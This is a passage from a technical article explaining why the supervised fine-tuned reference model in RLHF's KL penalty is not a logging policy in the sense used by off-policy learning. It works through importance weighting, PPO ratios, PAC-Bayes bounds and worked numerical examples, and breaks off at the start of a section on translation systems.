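# Why the supervised fine-tuned reference model is not a logging policy in language model reward fine-tuning

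## Learning from logged choices and fine-tuning against a reward model

Off-policy learning trains a new decision rule on records of the choices that an older rule made. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using human preferences. People compare the model's responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training raises the scores that this network gives to the language model's output. Both fields use the word policy for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context. In a web shop, the context is a visitor and the action is an item to display. For a language model, the context is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Practitioners in both fields often keep a new policy close to an older one, and many measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Because of these similarities,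 results from off-policy learning can seem to apply to RLHF.

### A recommender and its log

ZOZO, a Japanese fashion retailer, uses algorithms to choose which items to recommend on its site ZOZOTOWN, and it released some of the resulting records with *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020). In the version that *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses, the context is a list of 20 numbers describing the user, the action is one of 80 items, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Two policies collected the data. One picked items uniformly at random, and the other, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, showed an item more often when past clicks suggested it was more likely to be the best one.

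The logging policy, written $\pi_0$, is the policy that chose the actions in a dataset like this. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe each record as a context $x_i$, an action $a_i$, a reward $r_i$ and a propensity $p_i = \pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$, the probability with which the logging policy chose that action. The reward records a real event, such as whether a visitor clicked. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call such data biased and incomplete, because it over-represents the actions the old system favoured and has no feedback on the actions it did not choose. Companies often avoid this problem with an A/B test, in which they deploy each candidate policy and collect new data from it, whereas off-policy learning tries to use only the existing log.

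The basic tool is the inverse propensity estimate of a new policy's average reward:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}.$$

The factor $w_i$ is the importance weight, the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. Actions that the new policy would take more often count for more, and the others count for less. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs that $\pi_0$ might have produced equals the true expected reward of $\pi$. For a single context, with $\rho(x,a)$ the reward of action $a$, the proof takes two lines:

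$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\rho(x,a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right] &= \sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\rho(x,a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} \\
&= \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\rho(x,a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\rho(x,a)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The cancellation in the second line requires full support, meaning that $\pi_0$ must give every action a probability above zero in every context. If the old recommender never displays a certain coat, the first sum has no term for that coat, and the estimate omits any clicks the coat would have earned. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that without full support, it is easy to construct cases where learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows.

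Suppose the logging policy displays item A 80% of the time and item B 20% of the time, and visitors click on A at a rate of 5% and on B at a rate of 10%. The average reward in the log is 0.06. A new policy reverses the proportions, so its true average reward is 0.09. Its importance weights are 0.25 for A and 4 for B, and the weighted average of the logged rewards matches the true value, $0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.10 \times 4 = 0.09$. If the logging policy instead displays B only once in a thousand times, the estimate is still unbiased, but the weight on B is 800. A log of 10,000 records then contains about ten displays of B and perhaps one click on it. B contributes 0.08 to the estimate if there is one click, zero if there are none, and 0.16 if there are two.

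Without further assumptions, this variance is unbounded. London and Sandler replace any propensity below a floor $\tau$ with $\tau$ itself, which caps the weights at $1/\tau$. This introduces a cautious bias, since rewards are never negative and the change can only lower the estimated reward. Swaminathan and Joachims also clip the weights, but they add a penalty on the estimate's standard deviation, which favours policies whose choices the log represents well. London and Sandler instead regularize directly toward the logging policy, based on a PAC-Bayes bound that loosens as the new policy moves away from a prior fixed before the data are seen. The logging policy therefore also serves as the point from which a trainer measures how far the new policy has moved.

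### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard RLHF pipeline starts without any log of rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the SFT model.

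Next the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected member. The team then trained a reward model on the pairs. This network started as a copy of the SFT model, with a new last layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The usual link between such numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

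$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead means that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change them. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

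The resulting score is a proxy reward, a prediction of what a rater would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on a group they had left out. The models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another.

In the last step, the language model responds to another 31,000 prompts, which have no human labels, and the reward model scores the responses. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment because the model gives one response to a prompt, the reward model returns one number, and the episode ends. Swaminathan and Joachims also use "bandit" for the feedback in a recommender's log, which makes the two settings look even more alike. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise treats RLHF as a single-step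 problem, but one in which a learned model supplies the reward that would come from the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The objective and its optimum

Raising the proxy reward is only part of what the last step does. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

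where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reason for the penalty: it keeps the language model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses. As of 2026, Lambert reports, most RLHF implementations use this kind of penalty. It has become less common where an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model, as in much of the training of reasoning models, and Lambert notes that many such projects switch it off.

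The KL divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is the average log ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 under the reference model and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under a new policy. The first response contributes $0.25 \ln(0.25/0.70) = -0.26$, the second contributes nothing because its probability is unchanged, and the third contributes $0.50 \ln(0.50/0.05) = 1.15$. The total is 0.89 nats, and the only positive contribution comes from the third response, which was rare under the reference model and is now common. Reversing the two distributions, so that the average is taken under the reference model, gives 0.61 nats instead. RLHF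 takes the average under the new policy, which heavily penalizes putting probability where the reference model has little. In real training there are far too many possible responses to compute the sum, so trainers estimate it from sampled text.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

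In words, one multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of reward over $\beta$ and then divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. To see why this is the best policy, substitute the definition of $\pi^*$ into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ and rearrange. For each prompt the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

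The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reward model scores the three responses from the example 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
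| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The reference model's average proxy reward is 0.35. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum averages 0.81 and is 0.25 nats from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.5$ it averages 1.38 and is 1.11 nats away, so halving $\beta$ more than quadruples the distance. Under the formula, if the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimum does too, however large the response's finite reward.

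For a real language model, the formula cannot be evaluated directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) says the solution cannot be computed unless the reward has a very specific form. That paper also distinguishes the intended objective, which contains the true reward behind the raters' choices, from the empirical substitute that RLHF maximizes. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward the optimum of the substitute by generating responses, scoring them and adjusting the model.

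### Four distributions

It is easy to lose track of which policy is which, partly because one model can fill several places in the pipeline.

In a recommender system, the logging policy chose the actions in the dataset, which also records the reward of each chosen action. The denominator of the importance weight is the probability that the logging policy gave to the chosen action.

The reference model is the fixed model in the KL penalty. It does not have to be the SFT model, since some trainers use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. During training, the software computes the probability that the reference model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the responses that the current policy has generated.

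The source policies are the models or people that wrote the responses in the reward model's training comparisons. In the textbook version that Rafailov and colleagues present, the SFT model generates both responses in every pair. In practice, other sources are used too. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from supervised policies, but some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) included human-written summaries. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses a separate symbol, $\mu$, for the distribution behind the compared responses, which distinguishes it from $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" data comes from the most recent version of the policy, but Lambert explains that people who collect preference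 data use the term more loosely, to include responses from the same family of models.

The rollout policy is the recent copy of the language model that generates the responses scored during reinforcement learning. Its role is clearest in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO runs a copy of the policy with parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ to collect a batch of data, takes several optimization steps on that batch, and then replaces the old copy with the updated one. After the first step the model being trained no longer matches the one that generated the batch, and PPO corrects for the mismatch with the ratio

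$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where, for a language model, $a_t$ is a token and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. This is an importance weight of the same kind as the recommender's, and its denominator is the rollout policy's probability. The reference model does not appear in it. The ratio multiplies an estimate of how much better the action was than average. It starts at 1 for each batch, and PPO removes any gain from pushing it outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Lambert puts common practice at one to four gradient steps before the old copy gives way to a new one, so the denominator is never far out of date.

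PPO therefore limits movement from the rollout policy within each batch, while the RLHF penalty limits movement from the reference model over the whole run. The term "KL penalty" can be confusing because Schulman and colleagues also used it for a PPO variant they tested. Their penalty measures the distance between the old copy and the new one, averaged under the old copy, and does not involve a reference model. The variant did somewhat worse than clipping on their simulated robot tasks, with a best normalized score of 0.74 against 0.82.

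Much of the confusion probably arises because reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model, so the rollout policy and the reference model are identical for the first batch. If the comparisons also came from the SFT model, as in the textbook pipeline, the same network is initially the source policy, reference model and rollout policy. The rollout policy changes with the first update and keeps changing throughout training.

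Even in PPO, the policy that generates the data and the policy that anchors the update can be different. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) divides the two uses of $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ between a behavior policy, which generated the data and enters the off-policy correction, and a proximal policy, which controls the size of the update. When the experimenters trained PPO on data from several iterations back, performance fell quickly unless they separated the two policies. The proximal policy's age mattered, but it made no difference whether that policy had also generated the data.

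ZOZOTOWN's logging policies combine roles that can be separated. A logging policy supplies data that pairs each action with an observed reward. It also supplies the propensities that let an engineer reweight those rewards for a new policy, and it can serve as the center of regularization. Which of these roles does the SFT model play in RLHF?

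## The PAC-Bayes guarantee for a recommender trained on its logs

An engineer can use a log to estimate the reward a new policy would get. A guarantee bounds how far the true reward can fall below that estimate. The bound has to hold for every candidate policy at once, because training searches for the policy with the highest estimate and tends to find one whose estimate is too high by luck.

### From a variance penalty to a KL penalty

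Swaminathan and Joachims proved a limit of this kind. Let $\hat V_M(\pi)$ be the inverse propensity estimate with every importance weight capped at $M$, and let $V(\pi)$ be the true expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and at least 16 records, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, every policy in a chosen class satisfies

$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V_M(\pi) \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{18\, s_\pi^2\, C}{n}} \;-\; \frac{15\, M\, C}{n-1}, \qquad C = \ln\frac{10\,N}{\gamma}.$$

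Here $s_\pi^2$ is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and $N$ is a covering number, roughly the number of policies needed to approximate every member of the class closely. No KL divergence appears, and the logging policy enters only through the weights. A policy can have low variance without being close to the logging policy. London and Sandler point out that a policy that avoids all the logged actions has zero variance and an estimated reward of zero.

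Swaminathan and Joachims turned the variance term into a training method called POEM and tested it on four labelling tasks. On one of them, with 22 possible labels, the logging policy made 3.4 labelling errors per example. Training on the clipped estimate alone reduced this to 2.8, and adding the variance penalty reduced it to 2.2. They also made a logging policy progressively more deterministic. When it was almost fully deterministic, POEM only matched the logging policy's most likely predictions, since the log contained almost no alternatives to learn from.

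According to *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2023), the covering number cannot be computed even for simple policy classes, so POEM replaces it with a constant that the engineer tunes. London and Sandler's bound has a KL divergence in place of the covering number.

### London and Sandler's theorem

Their construction starts from hypotheses. A hypothesis $h$ is a deterministic rule that assigns one action to every context, such as one item to every possible visitor. A distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ over hypotheses defines a policy: draw a rule $h$ from $\mathbb{Q}$ and display $h(x)$. The probability of action $a$ is then

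$$\pi_{\mathbb{Q}}(a\mid x) = \Pr_{h\sim\mathbb{Q}}\{h(x)=a\}.$$

Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin proved that any policy can be written this way if the set of rules is rich enough.

London and Sandler work with risk, $R(\pi) = 1 - V(\pi)$, and estimate it with truncated propensities:

$$\hat R_\tau(\pi) = 1 - \frac{\tilde w_1 r_1 + \dots + \tilde w_n r_n}{n}, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\max(p_i,\tau)}.$$

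Their Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over draws of the log, every distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ satisfies

$$R(\pi_{\mathbb{Q}}) \;\le\; \hat R_\tau(\pi_{\mathbb{Q}}) + \sqrt{\frac{2\big(\hat R_\tau(\pi_{\mathbb{Q}}) - 1 + \tfrac1\tau\big)\big(\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}) + \ln\tfrac n\delta\big)}{\tau\,(n-1)}} + \frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}) + \ln\tfrac n\delta\big)}{\tau\,(n-1)}.$$

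The left side is the true risk of the new policy, and the first term on the right is its estimate from $n$ records. The other two terms are the slack, where $\tau$ is the truncation floor, $\delta$ is the probability of drawing a log for which the guarantee fails, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the prior, a distribution over hypotheses that the engineer fixes before seeing the log. PAC-Bayes writers call $\mathbb{Q}$ the posterior because the engineer chooses it afterwards.

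For example, an engineer has a log of 100,000 records, with $\delta = 0.05$, an estimated risk of 0.5, a floor of 0.1 and a KL divergence of 5 nats. Then $\ln(n/\delta)$ is 14.5, and the sum in the second bracket is 19.5. The square root is 0.193 and the last term is 0.004, so the slack is about 0.20. The engineer can be 95% confident that the true risk is below 0.70 and the expected reward is therefore at least 0.30.

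| KL divergence (nats) | Floor τ | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.01 |

Risk cannot exceed 1, so in this example any slack above 0.5 makes the bound vacuous. The KL divergence contributes little at first, since most of the 0.20 would remain even if the policy were identical to the prior. The floor matters far more, since lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the slack by ten. Bringing the slack back near 0.2 then takes about ten million records.

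### Where the KL term comes from

London and Sandler's proof adapts an older bound by David McAllester for any loss between 0 and 1. They define the loss of a single rule on a single record as

$$L_\tau(h,x,a,p,r) = 1 - \tau\, r\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{h(x)=a\}}{\max\{p,\tau\}}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{h(x)=a\}$ is 1 when the rule picks the logged action and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $\tau$ keeps the loss between 0 and 1. Averaging the loss over rules drawn from $\mathbb{Q}$ and over the log gives $1-\tau(1-\hat R_\tau)$. Averaging over all possible records instead of the log gives at least $1-\tau(1-R)$, since truncation can only reduce the credit a policy receives. McAllester's bound limits the gap between the two averages, and dividing by $\tau$ gives the theorem. This division also magnifies the gap, so a small floor makes the guarantee much looser.

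The KL term in bounds of this type comes from an inequality that holds for any bounded function $f$ of a hypothesis:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathbb{Q}}[f(h)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathbb{P}}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

Let $f(h)$ measure the error in evaluating rule $h$ from the log. If $h$ is chosen in advance, the log is fresh data and large errors are rare. The same is true on average over a prior $\mathbb{P}$ chosen in advance, which controls the last term. The engineer then picks $\mathbb{Q}$ after looking at the data, and the KL divergence accounts for that choice. The argument requires $\mathbb{P}$ to be independent of the log, but $\mathbb{P}$ need not have any connection with the policy that produced the log.

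### What the theorem assumes

The rewards must lie between 0 and 1 so that the loss stays within the range McAllester's bound covers. The log must also contain the true reward of each chosen action. If $r_i$ were the output of a reward model, the algebra would still work, but it would bound the average output of that model. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) notes that existing PAC-Bayes work on policy learning does not account for uncertainty in the rewards themselves.

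The propensities $p_i$ must be the logging policy's actual probabilities, because the proof relies on those probabilities cancelling with the weights. London and Sandler say that estimated propensities may work in practice, but that they cannot give a formal guarantee for such estimates without assumptions about the true logging policy. The theorem also assumes that one fixed policy chose every action and that the records are independent draws from an unchanging population of visitors.

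London and Sandler also assume full support, but the upper bound on risk holds without it because actions the logging policy never takes only make the estimate more pessimistic.

### The logging policy as prior

Nothing so far makes the logging policy the prior. London and Sandler show that it is an allowed choice, since the company fixed it before generating the data, and they argue that it is often a good one. They take softmax policies, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a linear score with weights $w$. The prior is a Gaussian distribution over $w$, centred on the logging policy's weights $\mu_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$. The posterior is a Gaussian centred on new weights $\mu$ with a variance $\sigma^2$ no larger than $\sigma_0^2$. For $d$ weights, with $D = \|\mu-\mu_0\|$ as the distance between the new centre and the old one,

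$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}) \;\le\; \frac12\Big(\frac{D}{\sigma_0}\Big)^2 + d\,\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}.$$

The first term is a squared distance from the old weights. Putting it into the theorem and simplifying gives a training objective: minimize the estimated risk plus

$$\frac{D^2}{\sigma_0^2\,\tau\,(n-1)}.$$

This is the penalty for moving away from the logging policy. For a fixed prior and floor, it is inversely proportional to the number of records, so more data allows the policy to move further. The coefficient $\beta$ in the RLHF objective does not depend on sample size in this way.

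A prior centred on zero is equally valid. It corresponds to displaying items uniformly at random and leads to the ordinary penalty on large weights, $\|\mu\|^2$. The bound in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) also holds for any fixed prior, though the paper says that the prior is usually set to the logging policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives this pairing of prior and logging policy as one reason for using PAC-Bayes.

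The theory therefore uses the logging policy both in the importance weights and as the prior, but only the weights require it. They need the probabilities of the policy that chose the logged actions in order to correct for the way the log over-represents some actions. In a theorem like this one, the prior could be a different policy, such as an SFT model, provided that the model was not trained on the log.

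London and Sandler also cover the case where the engineer does not know the old weights $\mu_0$. They fit a softmax model to the logged actions, ignoring the rewards, and center the penalty on the fitted weights. They prove a bound for this estimated center, with a small extra term for the error in the fit. The importance weights must still use the true propensities.

### Distance between rules and distance between actions

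The KL divergence in the theorem compares distributions over whole decision rules. The one in RLHF compares distributions over responses to a prompt. For every context the two are related by

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathbb{Q}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathbb{P}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}).$$

Once the context is fixed, the action is a function of the rule, and applying the same function to draws from two distributions cannot increase their KL divergence. A small divergence between two distributions over rules therefore implies a small divergence between the resulting distributions over actions, but the converse does not hold.

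Consider a shop with 1,000 types of visitor and two items. Under the prior, a rule assigns an item to each type by an independent fair coin toss. The new policy displays the better item 65% of the time. A trainer who measured only the average action-level divergence per visitor would get 0.046 nats. But a rule covers all 1,000 types, so their divergences add up, and every $\mathbb{Q}$ that produces the new policy is at least 46 nats from the prior. In the earlier example, a divergence of 46 nats would raise the slack from 0.20 to 0.35.

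With Gaussian weights the gap can be larger still. RLHF trains a single set of weights with no distribution around it, and as $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero, the term $d\ln(\sigma_0/\sigma)$ grows without limit, even if the model's responses hardly change. London and Sandler discuss this trade-off for their own models, where a small $\sigma^2$ makes the policy easier to compute with but increases the divergence. At $\sigma^2 = 1/n$ and a prior variance of 1, the divergence contains a term of $\tfrac d2 \ln n$, which alone is about 43,000 nats for a linear classifier with 7,840 weights and 59,000 records.

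Some PAC-Bayes bounds do use a divergence between action distributions. Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, prove one for any prior policy $\mu$ fixed in advance:

$$\big|V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \ln(4.19/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This bound looks much closer to RLHF, but it contains the factor $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the logging policy's probability for every action. So $\varepsilon$ can be no larger than one divided by the number of actions. A second version replaces $1/\varepsilon$ with $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. As printed, its conditions can hold only when $n\varepsilon$ is below about 0.5. The bound then exceeds 2, which makes it useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Gouverneur and colleagues also list PPO among the methods that bounds of this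 kind motivated, but PPO keeps each update close to the policy that generated the current batch.

### When the action is a 200-token response

A recommender with 80 items can keep every propensity above 0.001, but a language model cannot do this for whole responses. If a logging policy gives each token in a 200-token response a probability of one half, the propensity of the response is $0.5^{200}$, or about $6\times10^{-61}$.

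With $\tau = 0.1$, the truncated estimate divides by 0.1 instead of the logged response's much smaller probability. If the new policy is identical to the old one, each record adds at most $6\times10^{-60}$ to the estimated reward. The true average reward might be 0.5, but the estimated risk is 1 to nearly sixty decimal places. It is still almost exactly 1 for a policy that makes the logged response a trillion times more likely. The theorem then bounds the risk by 1 plus some slack, which is uninformative because the risk can never exceed 1. The estimated reward is non-negligible only if the policy puts substantial probability on the exact wording in the log, and making one such response nearly certain requires a KL divergence from the old policy of about 139 nats on that prompt alone.

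Lowering $\tau$ to the propensity itself would remove the bias, but with the other numbers unchanged, a slack of 0.20 would then require roughly $4\times10^{124}$ records. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of this length, so $1/\varepsilon$ in Gouverneur and colleagues' bound is at least that large. Their bound is therefore vacuous even when the KL divergence is exactly zero.

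The form of truncation partly causes this failure. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is 1 wherever the policies agree, however improbable the response, so their estimate stays meaningful near the logging policy. London and Sandler could not use this estimate because their proof requires one that is linear in the new policy, and capping the ratio breaks the linearity. The variance-based bound requires a covering number for the language model, and the ratio for a whole response is a product of 200 token ratios, which has a separate variance problem.

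### London and Sandler's experiments

They tested the penalty on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of 10 categories of clothing, and CIFAR-100, which has images of 100 kinds of object. They first trained a logging policy on 1,000 labelled images. This policy then sampled a label for each remaining training image, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected reward on test images, averaged over ten repetitions.

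| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Penalty on distance from zero | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| Variance penalty (POEM) | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| Penalty on distance from logging policy | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Same penalty, convex objective | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the variance penalty and the logging-policy penalties did equally well within statistical error. On CIFAR-100, only the policies anchored to the logging policy improved on it. Estimating the anchor from the logged actions barely changed the results. The fourth row became 0.795 and 0.546, and the fifth stayed the same.

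Another test supports treating the prior as a choice. As London and Sandler made the logging policy more uniform on the same kind of task, the advantage of anchoring to it faded. When they used a logging policy worse than random guessing, the ordinary penalty centred on zero worked better. The anchor helps when it is a good policy, which a logging policy may not be.

These results come from tuning the strength of the penalty on held-out data, so they do not show that the theorem was informative. With the experiments' floor of 0.01, 59,000 Fashion-MNIST records, an estimated risk of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.05$, the slack in Theorem 1 exceeds 2 even at zero KL divergence. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that the penalty keeps the squared distance but discards the bound's other terms, so the guarantee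 no longer applies to what the engineer optimizes.

### Tighter bounds since 2023

Sakhi and colleagues wanted a bound they could minimize directly, without tuning. In their 2023 tests on four datasets, a slightly tightened form of London and Sandler's bound never certified an improvement over the logging policy. They trace the weakness to McAllester's inequality, which is tight when the average loss is near 0, whereas the rescaled loss in the running example is $1 - 0.1\times0.5 = 0.95$. An inequality by Olivier Catoni is much tighter for losses near 1. Sakhi and colleagues proved that the bound based on it is never looser than the tightened form, and in the running example it reduces the slack from 0.20 to about 0.04. This bound certified an improvement in most of their settings. A third bound, which subtracts a constant from the rewards to reduce variance, certified one in every setting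 when they set the constant to one half.

The next improvement removed the floor. The 2024 estimator of Sakhi and colleagues replaces the reward divided by the propensity with a logarithm that grows more slowly. Written for rewards, their bound implies

$$V(\pi_{\mathbb{Q}}) \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi_{\mathbb{Q}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\lambda}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda r_i}{p_i}\Big) \;-\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P})+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n},$$

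where the engineer sets $\lambda$ in advance, for example to $2/\sqrt n$. In the running example the last term is 0.013, and the logarithm takes away at most another 3% of the estimate as long as the propensities are 0.1 or more. Across 200 simulated logs, minimizing this bound certified on average 26% of the possible improvement over the logging policy, and the learned policies achieved 37%. Aouali and colleagues took a different approach, deriving one bound that covers all the common ways of taming importance weights so that they could compare them on equal terms. They found that the standard methods hold up well.

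None of this makes the guarantee useful for the 200-token response. With the floor at the propensity, Catoni's inequality reduces the number of records required from about $10^{124}$ to about $10^{63}$. The logarithmic estimate has no floor, but to stay linear in the new policy it smooths the propensity instead of the ratio. If the new policy is identical to the old one and the log has 100,000 responses, each record then contributes about $10^{-56}$.

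Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, relax the assumption of a single fixed sampler by letting a company deploy each new policy, collect more data with it and retrain on everything so far. They also prove a version of the bound that allows the population of visitors to change over time. In their CIFAR-100 tests, which started from a uniformly random policy, the average reward was 0.207 after one round of training and 0.558 when the same number of interactions was split over 100 rounds. The prior stays at the first policy throughout, while each reward is weighted by the propensity of the policy in use when the visitor arrived. After 100 rounds, 99% of the log comes from policies other than the prior.

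## Machine translation systems that learned from logged user feedback

These bounds are vacuous for a 200-token response, but a training method can work without a guarantee, and researchers trained text generators on logged feedback years before ChatGPT. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) considers an online translation service. For each source sentence $x_t$, the deployed system displays one translation $y_t$, and the service records a reward $\delta_t$ between 0 and 1, based on a rating or on what the user does next. A new system then learns from the log. Like ZOZOTOWN's recommender, the deployed system is a logging policy because it chose every logged action and the rewards are for those actions.

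### A log without exploration

Unlike ZOZOTOWN's policies, which chose items partly at random, a commercial translation system always displays its most probable translation, because exploring would mean showing users translations it ranks lower. Every logged translation therefore has a propensity of 1, and every other translation has a propensity of 0, so full support fails almost completely. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) gives the number of possible outputs for a 100-token translation as $30{,}000^{100}$, and the log has feedback on only one of them. John Langford and colleagues proved in 2008 that off-policy learning is impossible in general if the logging system does not explore enough.

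With every propensity equal to 1, the inverse propensity estimate becomes

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \delta_t\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t).$$

No reward is negative, so raising the probability of a logged translation never lowers this estimate, even if the translation was bad. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove that a system maximizes the estimate by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, which makes it repeat all the old system's mistakes.

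They prove the same for the ordinary estimate with random logging, since dividing by a fixed propensity does not change whether raising a logged output's probability increases the estimate. The problem is worse for text than for a recommender. In a recommender's log, many similar visitors see different items, so a policy that shows one item more often must show another logged item less often. Most source sentences appear in a translation log only once, so a flexible enough model can raise all the logged probabilities together.

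### Two control variates

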